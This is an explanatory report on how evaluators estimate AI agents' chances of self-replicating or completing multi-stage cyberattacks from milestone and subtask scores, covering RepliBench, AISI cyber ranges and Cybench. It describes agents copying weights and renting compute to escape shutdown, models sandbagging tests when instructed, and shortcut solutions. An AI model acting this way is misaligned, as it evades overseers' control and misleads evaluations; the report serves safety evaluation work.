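An AI agent replicates itself if it copies its model to another computer and gets the copy running there. To do this without help, it would need money, computing power and access to its own weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. An agent with copies on computers outside its developer's control would be hard to shut down, so safety researchers want to detect this ability before an agent can use it. They therefore have to work with an end-to-end success rate of zero.

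Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024) proposed two ways to estimate a success rate that is too low to observe. The milestone method splits the task into stages and tests the agent on each. Expert best-of-N measures how much help the agent needs from a person. Both convert these measurements into an estimated probability of finishing the task, which a partial-credit score alone does not provide.

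### The milestone method

Evaluators first list the milestones that lead to the end of the task. For each one, they put the agent in a prepared state, as if it had already passed all the earlier milestones, and let it try several times to reach the next. They then multiply the success rates:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the probability of reaching milestone 2 from milestone 1. This is the product formula from the first section, with measured rates in place of a single average.

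The method can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent passes each with probability 0.2, so that it completes one full run in 625. An evaluator who does 100 full runs has an 85% chance of seeing no successes. With 100 tries at each milestone, the evaluator can expect about 20 successes at each, and the product of the four measured success rates will typically be within about 40% of the true rate. The same precision would take about 3,900 full runs. Højmark and colleagues proved that, for the same number of samples, the milestone estimate varies no more than an estimate from counting full successes. They note that engineers use a closely related technique, subset simulation, to estimate the risk of rare failures.

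The evaluator also has to decide where the prepared states come from. Phuong and colleagues used a "golden" solution written by a person. Højmark and colleagues drew them at random from runs in which the agent had passed the previous milestone, which is closer to what the agent would face alone. This method can't be used if the agent has never passed the previous milestone, which is the usual difficulty in self-replication tests.

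### A bound from forty failures

One of the tasks that Phuong and colleagues tested, "Implement paper", had four milestones. They ran Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra ten times from each starting point, and both models failed every time. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation that followed, which put the chance of completing one full trial below 1 in 2,700.

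The number comes from a Bayesian calculation that starts with every success rate from 0 to 1 being equally likely at each milestone. After ten failures, low rates become more likely and the average falls to 1/12. Multiplying the averages for the four milestones gives about 1 in 20,700. The published figure is higher because it is the upper end of a 97.5% interval, which allows for the chance that a better agent was unlucky.

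With no successes in the data, the bound depends only on the number of milestones and the number of tries. If the evaluators had split the same task into eight milestones and seen ten failures at each, the product of the averages would have been about 1 in 430 million. That figure would be justified if the eight milestones were separate obstacles. If one missing skill caused all eight failures, the finer division would add very little evidence, and a model that acquired the skill might pass all eight milestones at once.

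The bound also can't predict a later success. Pro and Ultra had the same record, so they received the same bound regardless of any difference between them. A milestone score can be a leading indicator only once an agent passes some milestones and fails others, and neither model passed any on this task.

### When the estimates are too low

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten tasks (see the first section). Its estimates were fairly accurate when runs had to pass the milestones in order, but most were too low when only the final answer counted. The agents used GPT-4o, or GPT-3.5 Turbo on some easier tasks, and worked with a command line, Python code and puzzles. The researchers could check the estimates only because these agents succeeded often enough to measure their success rates directly, so the test doesn't show how large the error is on tasks with a success rate of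 one in a million.

The estimate leaves out runs in which the agent succeeds by skipping or reordering milestones, so it can be lower than the true success rate. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a crossword, which people can solve in almost any order. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent completes the prescribed route in 12% of runs and reaches the right answer some other way in a quarter of the rest. Its true success rate is 34%, nearly three times the estimate.

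Underestimating a dangerous ability is more harmful than overestimating it. The underestimate could also grow as models improve, because a stronger agent is likely to know more ways around an obstacle, such as renting computing power from a company that the evaluators hadn't considered. If the next model succeeds by a new route, its success rate on the old milestones may not change.

### The price of expert help

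When an agent cannot get past a milestone, Phuong and colleagues use expert best-of-N. At every step, the agent's model writes N possible next actions. The evaluators sort these from most to least probable according to the model, and an expert picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. The agent carries out that action, and the process repeats until the task is finished.

The expert's help has a price in bits, the unit of information. Choosing the i-th proposal on the list costs

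log₂(i(i + 1)) bits,

which is 1 bit for the first proposal, 2.6 for the second, 3.6 for the third and 6.8 for the tenth. An expert who has to go further down the list is supplying more of the knowledge that the agent lacks. To turn the total into an estimated success rate, the evaluators multiply the corresponding probabilities over all k steps:

P(task) ≈ 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × … × 1/(iₖ(iₖ + 1))

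The fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1 over an infinite list, so they can serve as the probabilities that the agent would have chosen the proposal at each position by itself. These probabilities come from the formula, not from measurement, and are the same regardless of the task or the quality of the proposals.

This causes a large error even when the agent needs no help. If every proposal at a step is good, the agent would almost certainly make progress by itself. The expert takes the first proposal, but the formula still counts 1 bit, which halves the estimated success rate. Over 20 such steps, the estimate falls to about one in a million for an agent that would almost always succeed. If the agent does the same work in 40 shorter steps, the estimate falls to about one in a trillion.

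Højmark and colleagues explain the problem in terms of importance sampling, a standard way to study rare events. A researcher makes the event more common, then multiplies each result by a weight to correct for the change. The right weight is the probability of an outcome under the agent's normal behaviour divided by its probability with the expert's guidance. When all the proposals are good, the guidance changes almost nothing and the weight should be close to 1, but the formula's weight never exceeds 1/2.

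The formula could also overestimate the agent's chances at a single step. If only one of ten proposals is good and it is first on the list, the formula gives the agent a 1/2 probability of choosing it, though the agent might do so only once in ten tries. On the ten test tasks, however, the estimates were always too low and had little correlation with the agents' actual success rates.

The number of bits could still fall from one model to the next, even if both fail the whole task, because the expert finds good proposals nearer the top of the list. That would be a sign of progress that the success rate can't show. It would not indicate how much progress remains, because two tasks with the same total in bits can have very different success rates, and adding trivial steps can raise an easy task's total without limit. The method also takes a lot of expert time, since an expert must read several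 proposals at every step, and another expert might choose differently.

### One attempt or many

The figure of 1 in 2,700 is for a single trial. An agent outside a test could try many times, and the risk then depends on how much it loses when an attempt fails, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues worked out.

They call a record with no successes a clean sheet, and a series of attempts a campaign. Each attempt is a try at one milestone. Under one rule, any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, so it needs an unbroken run of successes through all the milestones. Under another rule, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, and a failure costs only the attempt. If the success rate p at each of k milestones is low and the agent has B attempts, its chance of finishing is approximately

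B × pᵏ if every failure erases all progress

(Bp)ᵏ / k! if the agent keeps its progress.

With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk under the first rule and multiplies it by 16 under the second, as long as the risk remains small.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to the forty failures on "Implement paper" to calculate how many attempts an agent could have before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start (185 with a more exact, computer-assisted proof), but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

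Forty failures can't rule out a success rate of about 8.8% at each milestone, since an agent with that rate would fail all forty tests 2.5% of the time. If each failure erases its progress, such an agent needs four successes in a row to finish the task, and its chance of doing so within 100 attempts is about 0.5%. If it keeps its progress, it needs four successes in total, and its chance is about 98%. An evaluator who sees only failures could therefore be unable to exclude an agent that would almost always finish the task within 100 attempts.

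Self-replication probably lies between the two rules. An agent doesn't lose the money it has obtained when it fails to rent a server, and its files usually survive a mistake. But if a company notices what the agent is doing and closes the agent's account, several milestones may be lost at once. The researchers also cover mixed cases like this, where progress is safe at some checkpoints and not at others.

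The number of tests needed depends heavily on whether a failure erases the agent's progress. To support a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 across a million attempts at a task with four milestones, evaluators would need about 1,200 failed tests if every failure erases progress, and about 16 million if the agent keeps it.

All these figures depend on what the preprint calls the transport assumption, which is that the success rate in the tests is at least as high as the agent's chance of success at the same milestone in real use, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The tests cannot verify this. The assumption fails if the agent learns from its mistakes, or if the states it reaches by itself are easier to continue from than the prepared ones. The model also assumes that there are no alternative routes, which Højmark and colleagues found to be common even on tasks chosen for their fixed order.

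The assumption can also fail when one cause affects every milestone. Suppose that in one campaign out of ten, the agent starts with an approach that works at every milestone, and in the other nine it starts with one that works at none. Evaluators who start a new run for each test will measure a 10% success rate at each milestone. If there are four milestones, multiplying those rates gives an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of finishing, but the real chance is 1 in 10.

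### RepliBench and the rise in component scores

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a benchmark called RepliBench, which tests separate skills that an agent would need for self-replication. Its tasks cover obtaining computing power, obtaining a model's weights, copying the model onto new computers, and keeping it running there. In one task, the agent has to pass a know-your-customer check, which financial companies use to verify a customer's identity. In another, it has to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

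The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute still judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", because the tasks are simplified and a real attempt would require an agent to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing.

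The improvement was also uneven across stages. In the third quarter of 2025, the five highest-scoring models did best on simplified versions of the early stages, in which they had to obtain money and computing power. They struggled to copy a model onto the new computers and keep access to them. An average over all the tasks can hide poor performance on stages like these, as in the ten-step example in the first section.

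Some of the rise might reflect better elicitation as well as better models. On a set of hacking tasks, the institute found that its best harness reached a 25% success rate with about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one. A forecaster extrapolating the RepliBench scores would have to know how much of the increase came from better elicitation.

The report is also retrospective. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), it brings together two years of government-led testing, so the institute must have tested the early-2023 model some time after its release. Nobody in 2023 could have used that model's score of under 5% to predict the later rise, and the report contains no forecast of when the component scores would lead to a complete replication.

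### What a high subtask score can show

The institute described the evidence for self-replication outside controlled environments as limited. Researchers therefore have no record of successes and failures to check what a given RepliBench score implies. They can still work out the range of success rates consistent with a set of subtask scores.

Suppose a task has four necessary stages and, in runs where the agent tries all of them, it passes each with probability p. The chance of passing all four is at most p, and equals p only if the same runs succeed at every stage. The chance is lowest when the failures overlap as little as possible. If they don't overlap at all, a fraction 4(1 − p) of the runs fail, so the chance of passing all four is 4p − 3. If 4p − 3 is negative, the lowest possible chance is zero.

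| Success rate at each stage | Lowest possible success on all four | If the stages are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0% | 13% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 32% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 60% | 66% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 80% | 81% | 95% |

An agent that passes each of four stages 60% of the time could still never finish the whole sequence, or could finish it as often as 60% of the time. Some success is certain only if the pass rate for each stage is above 75%, or above 95% if there are 20 stages. The calculation also assumes that the test stages are as hard as the real ones and that the list is complete. RepliBench meets neither condition, because its tasks are simplified and don't require the agent to get through the whole sequence undetected.

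High scores remove an argument for safety. In early 2023, an evaluator could reasonably say that models were very unlikely to replicate because they failed nearly all of the component tasks. By summer 2025, that argument no longer held for the early stages, so evaluators who wanted to make it had to rely on the later stages and on the difference between the tests and the real world.

Low scores are more informative. An agent that passes a necessary stage 1% of the time can't finish more than 1% of its runs, however good it is at everything else. But a low score reflects the agent's ability only if the elicitation is good and the agent is trying. The AISI found that some models can deliberately do worse on a test than they could, which is called sandbagging, when instructed to. It also found that its detection methods may become less effective as models improve, though it had not caught a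 model sandbagging intentionally during its testing runs.

### Subtask scores as alert thresholds

Developers can also use subtask scores to decide when to look more closely at a model, a decision that doesn't require an exact success rate. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Google sets alert thresholds for these levels, which may combine test results with expert judgement, to flag when a model may reach a critical level before its next assessment.

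When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google's staff and, where needed, outside experts assess how close it is to the critical level, and the company draws up a response plan. The main response is usually to add safeguards. If Google judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, it may move the threshold instead.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives an example from hacking. Google used 12 hard challenges, each testing a single skill that could be a bottleneck for an attacker, such as writing code to exploit a known vulnerability. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of them, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, which put it above the alert threshold. Google then looked at preliminary results on 13 newer challenges that simulate complete, multi-stage attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish, and Google concluded that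 it had not reached the critical level.

Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if one of them worked, so the score of 11 out of 12 doesn't mean that the model succeeded in 92% of its attempts. An agent that succeeds 2% of the time has a 98% chance of passing such a test in 200 attempts. Lenient scoring is reasonable for a test meant to warn of danger, since an attacker can also try repeatedly, but it makes the gap between 11 of 12 and 0 of 13 less surprising. An agent that can perform each skill only occasionally will rarely manage several in a row. In two of the 11 solved challenges, the model found an unintended shortcut. Google counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them as intended.

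Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third party's record of a Google document, reports the same result for a later model. The subtask scores therefore gave a warning first, as a leading indicator should, but how early it came won't be known until a model reaches the critical level. A warning several models early may leave useful time for precautions, or it may show that the single-skill challenges were too easy to predict much about complete attacks. The warning did at least lead Google to keep safeguards in place while it developed harder tests.

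Google uses RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that each take a person several hours, and considers it a suitable leading indicator of whether a model could speed up AI development. The benchmark covers only a small part of what AI researchers do, so Google reasons that a model that does badly on it is unlikely to accelerate the whole field. Google doesn't claim that a high score means a model is likely to do so. Gemini 3 Pro remained well below the alert threshold.

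An alert threshold is hard to judge as a forecast if the company can change it. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did not, but in the meantime Google had revised its framework to focus more directly on expected real-world harm. Readers who see only the two results might think the newer model was less capable. The revision may well have been an improvement, but to learn whether crossing a threshold predicts later success, researchers also need to see how new models score against the old threshold.

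Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* no longer has a separate critical level for self-replication. The first version, released in May 2024, listed autonomy as an area of risk, but the April 2026 version has no area by that name. Its closest equivalent covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to avoid basic oversight and to use facts about its own deployment. Google places this at a lower "tracked" level, which calls for regular risk assessments once a model reaches it, and defines alert thresholds only for critical levels. An increase in an agent's ability to rent servers or copy weights, which RepliBench measures, would not by itself cross any threshold named in the framework.

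## Steps completed on a simulated network attack

Self-replication tests have produced subtask scores, but no complete replication to compare them with. Hacking tests allow a better check because AISI, which built RepliBench, has put successive models through the same long attack, and some have finished it. The attacks take place on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that the institute builds for testing.

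### Results on "The Last Ones"

"The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, from first exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones. The evaluators told the agent whether it had finished, but not how far it had got. AISI's graded score is the average number of steps completed, which gives partial credit.

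The number of steps completed rose while the end-to-end success rate was still zero. According to the technology news site The Decoder, AISI's chart shows older models such as GPT-4o levelling off early. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps over ten runs but never finished the attack.

The first complete runs came in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, and the average was still rising at that limit. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

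Models got further into the attack, and later some of them finished it, as one would hope if steps completed were a leading indicator. But each model had only ten runs. Two models with the same true success rate would fairly often differ by three or more completions out of ten, so the rise from 3 to 6 is only weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better at this attack.

### Where the higher average came from

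The April average of 22 includes the three complete runs. The following arithmetic, which uses AISI's rounded averages, separates them from the rest:

10 runs × 22 steps = 220 steps

3 complete runs × 32 steps = 96 steps

(220 − 96) / 7 = 17.7 steps per unfinished run.

Mythos Preview's unfinished runs therefore ended only about two steps later, on average, than those of Opus 4.6. If its three complete runs had ended at 17.7 steps too, its overall average would have been 17.7 instead of 22, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The complete runs account for about 4.3 of the six-step difference between the two models.

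Most of the rise in the average from 16 to 22 steps happened because the model had begun to finish the attack, so the rise could not have been used to predict that. The average is useful for prediction only in models that never finish, and the highest such average before the first completions was 16, from Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview may have improved throughout the attack, even though its unfinished runs changed little. A model that gets better at every step will complete some of its longer runs, leaving the runs that went badly in the unfinished group. In a chain of 32 equally hard steps, an improvement that raised the overall average from 16 to 22 steps would raise the average of the unfinished runs by only about two, from roughly 11.6 to 13.5. The observed change is about the same size.

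### An equal-step check

AISI published no formula for converting steps into a completion rate, but the simplest chain from the first section supplies one. If the agent passes each of the 32 steps with the same probability p and cannot retry, then

average steps completed = p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p)

completion rate = p³².

The table gives the results of solving the first equation for p, using the observed average, and putting p into the second. It also gives the probability of seeing no more completions than AISI did if the calculated rate were true.

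| Model | Average steps | Calculated p | Calculated completion rate | Completions observed | Probability of so few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0.953 | 22% | 0 of 10 | 9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 0.976 | 46% | 3 of 10 | 25% |

Both models did worse than the formula predicts, but ten runs are too few to rule out either prediction. An agent that finishes 22% of the time will fail all ten runs about one time in 11, and an agent that finishes 46% of the time will often finish only three.

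More runs would settle the question cheaply. If Opus 4.6 had failed three more runs, the probability of its record would have fallen below 5%, a common threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. AISI later put the cost of a 100-million-token run with that model at roughly $85, so three would have cost about $255. For Mythos Preview, the same 30% completion rate over 40 runs would be enough to reject the calculated 46%.

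The averages are also uncertain. The formula implies that the number of steps completed in a chain like this has a standard deviation of about 11 between runs. The standard error is then 3.6 steps for an average of ten runs, and about 5 steps for the difference between two such averages. If real runs vary this much, a rise from 16 to 22 steps is not much larger than chance alone could produce.

A very different explanation fits the results equally well. Suppose an agent always completes the first 16 steps, then meets one serious obstacle, and always finishes if it gets past it. An average of 16 then means a completion rate of zero, and an average of 22 means a rate of 37.5%, since 16 + 16 × 0.375 = 22. This example relies on hindsight, because it places the obstacle where the results suggest one. But it shows that Opus 4.6's score had the ambiguity described in the first section. The model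 could already have been finishing about one run in five, or it could have been stuck at the only serious obstacle.

Counting the runs that ended at each step would help to distinguish equally hard steps from a single obstacle. If the steps are equally hard, about a fifth of Opus 4.6's runs should end before the fifth step is complete, whereas a single obstacle should stop them all at the same place. AISI's chart shades the range between the best and worst runs, but these counts would be more useful for forecasting than either the range or the average.

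### Notice before the first completions

Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. A forecaster who treated an average of 16 steps as a sign that completion was near would have had at most two months' notice, minus the time AISI needed to run its tests.

A forecaster who extended the trend in the average to 32 steps would have expected the first success much later than it happened. The average reaches 32 only when every run succeeds, but the first completions came when it was 22. To predict the first success, the forecaster would have needed to estimate the chance of an unusually good run, which depends on how runs are spread around the average.

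Success came with even less warning on AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete it. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness with industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in sections on ordinary IT. By May, the newer checkpoint had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

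A step count doesn't measure the difficulty of steps that the agent hasn't reached. In April, the model had not got past the IT sections, and an observer might reasonably have thought that it could also fail on the industrial ones. The newer checkpoint got through both. Evaluators could have learned something about the difficulty of the later steps with the milestone method described earlier, by starting the April model beyond the IT sections and measuring how often it finished.

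A forecast about "the next model" can also miss improvements between checkpoints of the current one. AISI noted that later versions of the same model can change AISI's estimate of what the most advanced systems can do. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower under the same product name, so a forecaster who waited for a new name would have missed it.

The step counts on "The Last Ones" moved early enough to be a leading indicator, but AISI did not test them by making a dated forecast in either of these posts. In April, the institute said it expected scores to improve with larger token budgets, but did not name a completion rate or a date. In May, it fitted a curve to the length of shorter hacking tasks that models could complete, and described the curve as "not a future prediction".

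### Counting steps of unequal difficulty

A simple count of completed steps depends on where the hard steps come, as the ten-step example in the first section showed. If a hard step comes before five easy ones, an agent that learns to pass it gains six steps at once, and the score jumps just as end-to-end success does.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model tested in July, shows how similar early progress can lead to different results. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its average progress on "The Last Ones" was similar to that of Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. It ended about as far into the attack as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. On AISI's separate tests of individual hacking skills, however, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. Anyone judging it by those tests would have overestimated how far it could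 get in a long attack, though AISI treats the results from simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

AISI could not tell from the step counts whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it cannot keep a long plan going. *CyScenarioBench*, which describes hacking scenarios built by the security company Irregular, reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or fix their own errors. The cause affects the forecast because a missing skill might block one step and leave the rest easy, while poor planning would lower the chance of success at every later step.

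Irregular has tried to improve on simple counting. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* sets out a method for rating the difficulty of each step in a scenario before any AI system attempts it. Assessors use written scales to score the demands of a step in five areas, such as gathering information and avoiding detection. The combined score for a step usually lies between 0 and 10, where scores below 4 suit a newcomer to security research and scores of 9 or more require top specialists. The step scores s₁ to sₙ then combine into a score for the whole scenario:

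S = ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

SOLVE+ score = S + (planning score) / 5

The planning score, also out of 10, measures how hard it is to coordinate the whole operation. The exponentials give hard steps far more weight than easy ones, and subtracting n − 1 means that a step with a score of 0 adds nothing. The total is always at least the score of the hardest step.

Irregular's worked example is a ten-step scenario modelled on a known espionage group. The hardest step scores 3.4, the next hardest 3.0, and an easy step 0.8. The planning score is 4.2 and the total is 5.4. A simple count would give each step 10% of the credit. If evaluators instead gave credit in proportion to e^s − 1, the quantity that a step with score s adds inside the logarithm, the hardest step would get about 31%, the next about 20%, and the easy one about 1%. Irregular reports the step scores and does not propose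 this credit scheme, but the calculation shows how much a simple count can misrepresent progress.

The formula also has a useful connection with the product of probabilities from the first section. Suppose that an agent's chance pᵢ of passing step i depends on the step's score as follows:

−ln pᵢ = a(e^sᵢ − 1)

Here a is a number that describes the agent, and is smaller for a more capable one. Adding up the logarithms over all the steps gives

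−ln(completion rate) = a(e^S − 1),

which has the same form as the equation for a single step. In the worked example, S is 5.4 − 4.2/5 = 4.56. Leaving the planning score aside, an agent that completes the scenario half the time would need a to be about 0.0073. It would then pass the hardest step 81% of the time and the easy one 99% of the time. Evaluators could in principle estimate a from the steps an agent already reaches and use it to predict the completion rate.

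That would explicitly map the proxy to success, which a plain step count does not do. But it is an assumption made here for illustration, and Irregular has not claimed that agents behave this way. The SOLVE+ scores measure difficulty for people, since difficulty for models is less established. A model may easily complete a step that takes a human expert days, or fail at one a newcomer could do. Irregular acknowledges that the scale is subjective and calls the current version early. To test whether its scores improve forecasts, evaluators would have to rate the steps in a range such as "The Last Ones", compare the ratings with how often agents pass each step, and then predict the completion rate of a model they had not yet tested.

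### What undefended ranges leave untested

Both ranges were easier than many real targets. They had no security staff or defensive software, and the agent started with network access and faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had been given access. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should include active defenders.

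An agent on an undefended range can retry a failed step using only more tokens, but in a monitored network every attempt adds to the risk of discovery. Suppose defenders have a 3% chance of stopping the attack at each of 32 steps. The agent would get past them all only 38% of the time (0.97³²), so a 60% completion rate without defenders would fall to about 23%. If the agent needed several noisy attempts at each step, the rate would fall further. Two agents with the same step count on "The Last Ones" could therefore have very different chances against a defended network.

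AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. End-to-end success thus went from zero to every completed run, with no intermediate model in the published results.

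This jump surprised AISI. Constantin quotes its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". CursDeGuvernare's Romanian news article *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* adds that models' hacking abilities had exceeded the institute's forecasts even though the institute kept raising them during 2026. It is unclear whether AISI used step counts in those forecasts. Step counts would also be harder to use on Zero Energy, because its designers planted no route whose steps they could list in advance.

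Even Zero Energy is an incomplete test of a defended network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the range had automated protection on its machines but no security team, and that no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had switched off one important Windows protection for technical reasons, and a network misconfiguration gave the agents better initial access than AISI intended. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were also disabled. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the design, warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

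## Partial credit on hacking, computer-use and freelance benchmarks

The tests on "The Last Ones" covered a few models and a single attack. Benchmarks with dozens of tasks allow a broader comparison, because their developers often publish both a graded score and an end-to-end success rate for each model. If graded scores predict success, models with higher scores should generally be the first to finish whole tasks, either themselves or through their successors.

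### Cybench's subtasks

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collects 40 tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, in which security specialists attack a prepared system to retrieve a secret string called the flag. It divides tasks into subtasks, each a question with one correct answer. For a task about a flawed login page, the subtasks are to identify the file that holds the account credentials, the file that contains the security hole, the operator that causes it, the type of value that exploits it and, finally, the flag.

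In unguided mode, which measures end-to-end success, the agent gets only the task and up to 15 rounds of action. In subtask mode, the agent gets the questions in order, with up to five rounds and one answer for each. The subtask score is the share of questions it answers correctly. Guided success means it correctly answers the last question, which asks for the flag. The table gives results from one attempt per task.

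| Model | Subtask score | Guided success | Unguided success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 46.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.9% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 36.8% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 28.7% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20.5% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 15.2% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.7% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.2% | 7.5% | 5.0% |

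The models rank in a broadly similar order on subtask score and unguided success, with a rank correlation of about 0.83. The agreement is weakest at the top, where o1-preview had the highest subtask score but solved four tasks unguided, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven. With only 40 tasks and one attempt at each, a difference of three tasks could easily be due to chance.

o1-preview's lead looks interesting in hindsight because it was an early reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and most leading agents since have been reasoning models. But this is one case, chosen after the outcome was known, and nobody at the time used the subtask scores to predict how many tasks the next models would solve. The dated forecast for Cybench, which falls under general capability scores, did not use them either.

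The questions also contain hints. An agent that reads "What is the vulnerable operator used in this file?" learns that an operator is the problem and where to look. The subtask score therefore measures how well an agent follows steps chosen by an expert, whereas an unguided agent has to work out the steps itself. The subtasks also aren't strictly necessary for solving the task. In the login example, GPT-4o named the wrong file as the source of the security hole but still got the flag, scoring four out of five. Multiplying the success rates for the questions, as in the milestone method, would not give the chance of solving the task.

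Guided success may be the more useful early sign, since the tasks an agent can solve with hints may be the next ones it solves alone. Unguided, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. With the questions, GPT-4o solved one that had taken a team 52 minutes. In another experiment, with three attempts and a different harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one that had taken just over two hours. To test this, researchers would need to check whether later models solved those tasks unguided before others of similar difficulty.

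### Checkpoints scored from run logs

An evaluator can avoid giving hints by letting the agent work alone and scoring the record of its run afterwards. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, did this with DeepRed, a benchmark of ten hacking challenges that run on complete virtual machines. They used published solutions to define checkpoints, such as recovering a password or getting a first foothold on the target. One language model summarises the log of each run, and another uses the summary to identify which checkpoints the agent passed.

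In preliminary tests, no agent obtained the root flag, the final secret, on any of the ten challenges. Over three runs per challenge, GPT-5.1 Codex Max still passed 35% of the checkpoints on average, the next-best model 22% and the weakest 5%. DeepRed thus separates models that a pass-or-fail score would barely distinguish. Without complete runs to compare, it is unknown whether DeepRed also ranks models by how close they are to finishing.

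The run logs give some reason to doubt that partial credit predicts full success. Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 of up to 60 steps, then tended to get lost. Some gained access to an ordinary user account and searched for the flag without trying to get administrator rights. A better model could pass many more of the early checkpoints, which mostly reward exploration, without getting better at the later stages.

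The scores also depend on the grading models. Al-Kaswan and colleagues measured agreement with human raters using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The best pair of grading models reached 0.72. Every pair that used Grok 4.1 Fast to write the summaries had a kappa below zero, probably because the summaries had lost or distorted the evidence. If an evaluator changes the grading model between two generations of agents, the scores can change even if the agents haven't improved.

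### Failing a step and never reaching it

An agent that misses a late checkpoint may have failed at that step or never reached it. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built hacking tasks that separate these two cases in *Beyond End-to-End Success*. In their main task, an agent has to find a value generated by the system, carry out a series of other actions, then use the value to gain access. Seeing the value is the key checkpoint, because only an agent that has seen it can be tested on remembering it.

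Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash finished five of the first 15 runs. It saw the value in only six, including those five. Its trouble was mainly in finding the value, which the end-to-end score alone could not distinguish from poor memory. The run logs suggested that it missed the value because it kept trying to log in to one service when it should have been exploring the others.

Shao and colleagues tested this explanation on 92 new versions of the task. In one condition, the agent received a short message saying which services were web servers and which one was for remote login. In another, it received a message of the same length with no useful information. They then repeated the same experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash.

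| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the value, uninformative message | 65.5% | 98.9% |
| Finished, uninformative message | 64.4% | 44.0% |
| Saw the value, helpful message | 95.4% | 79.1% |
| Finished, helpful message | 94.3% | 30.8% |

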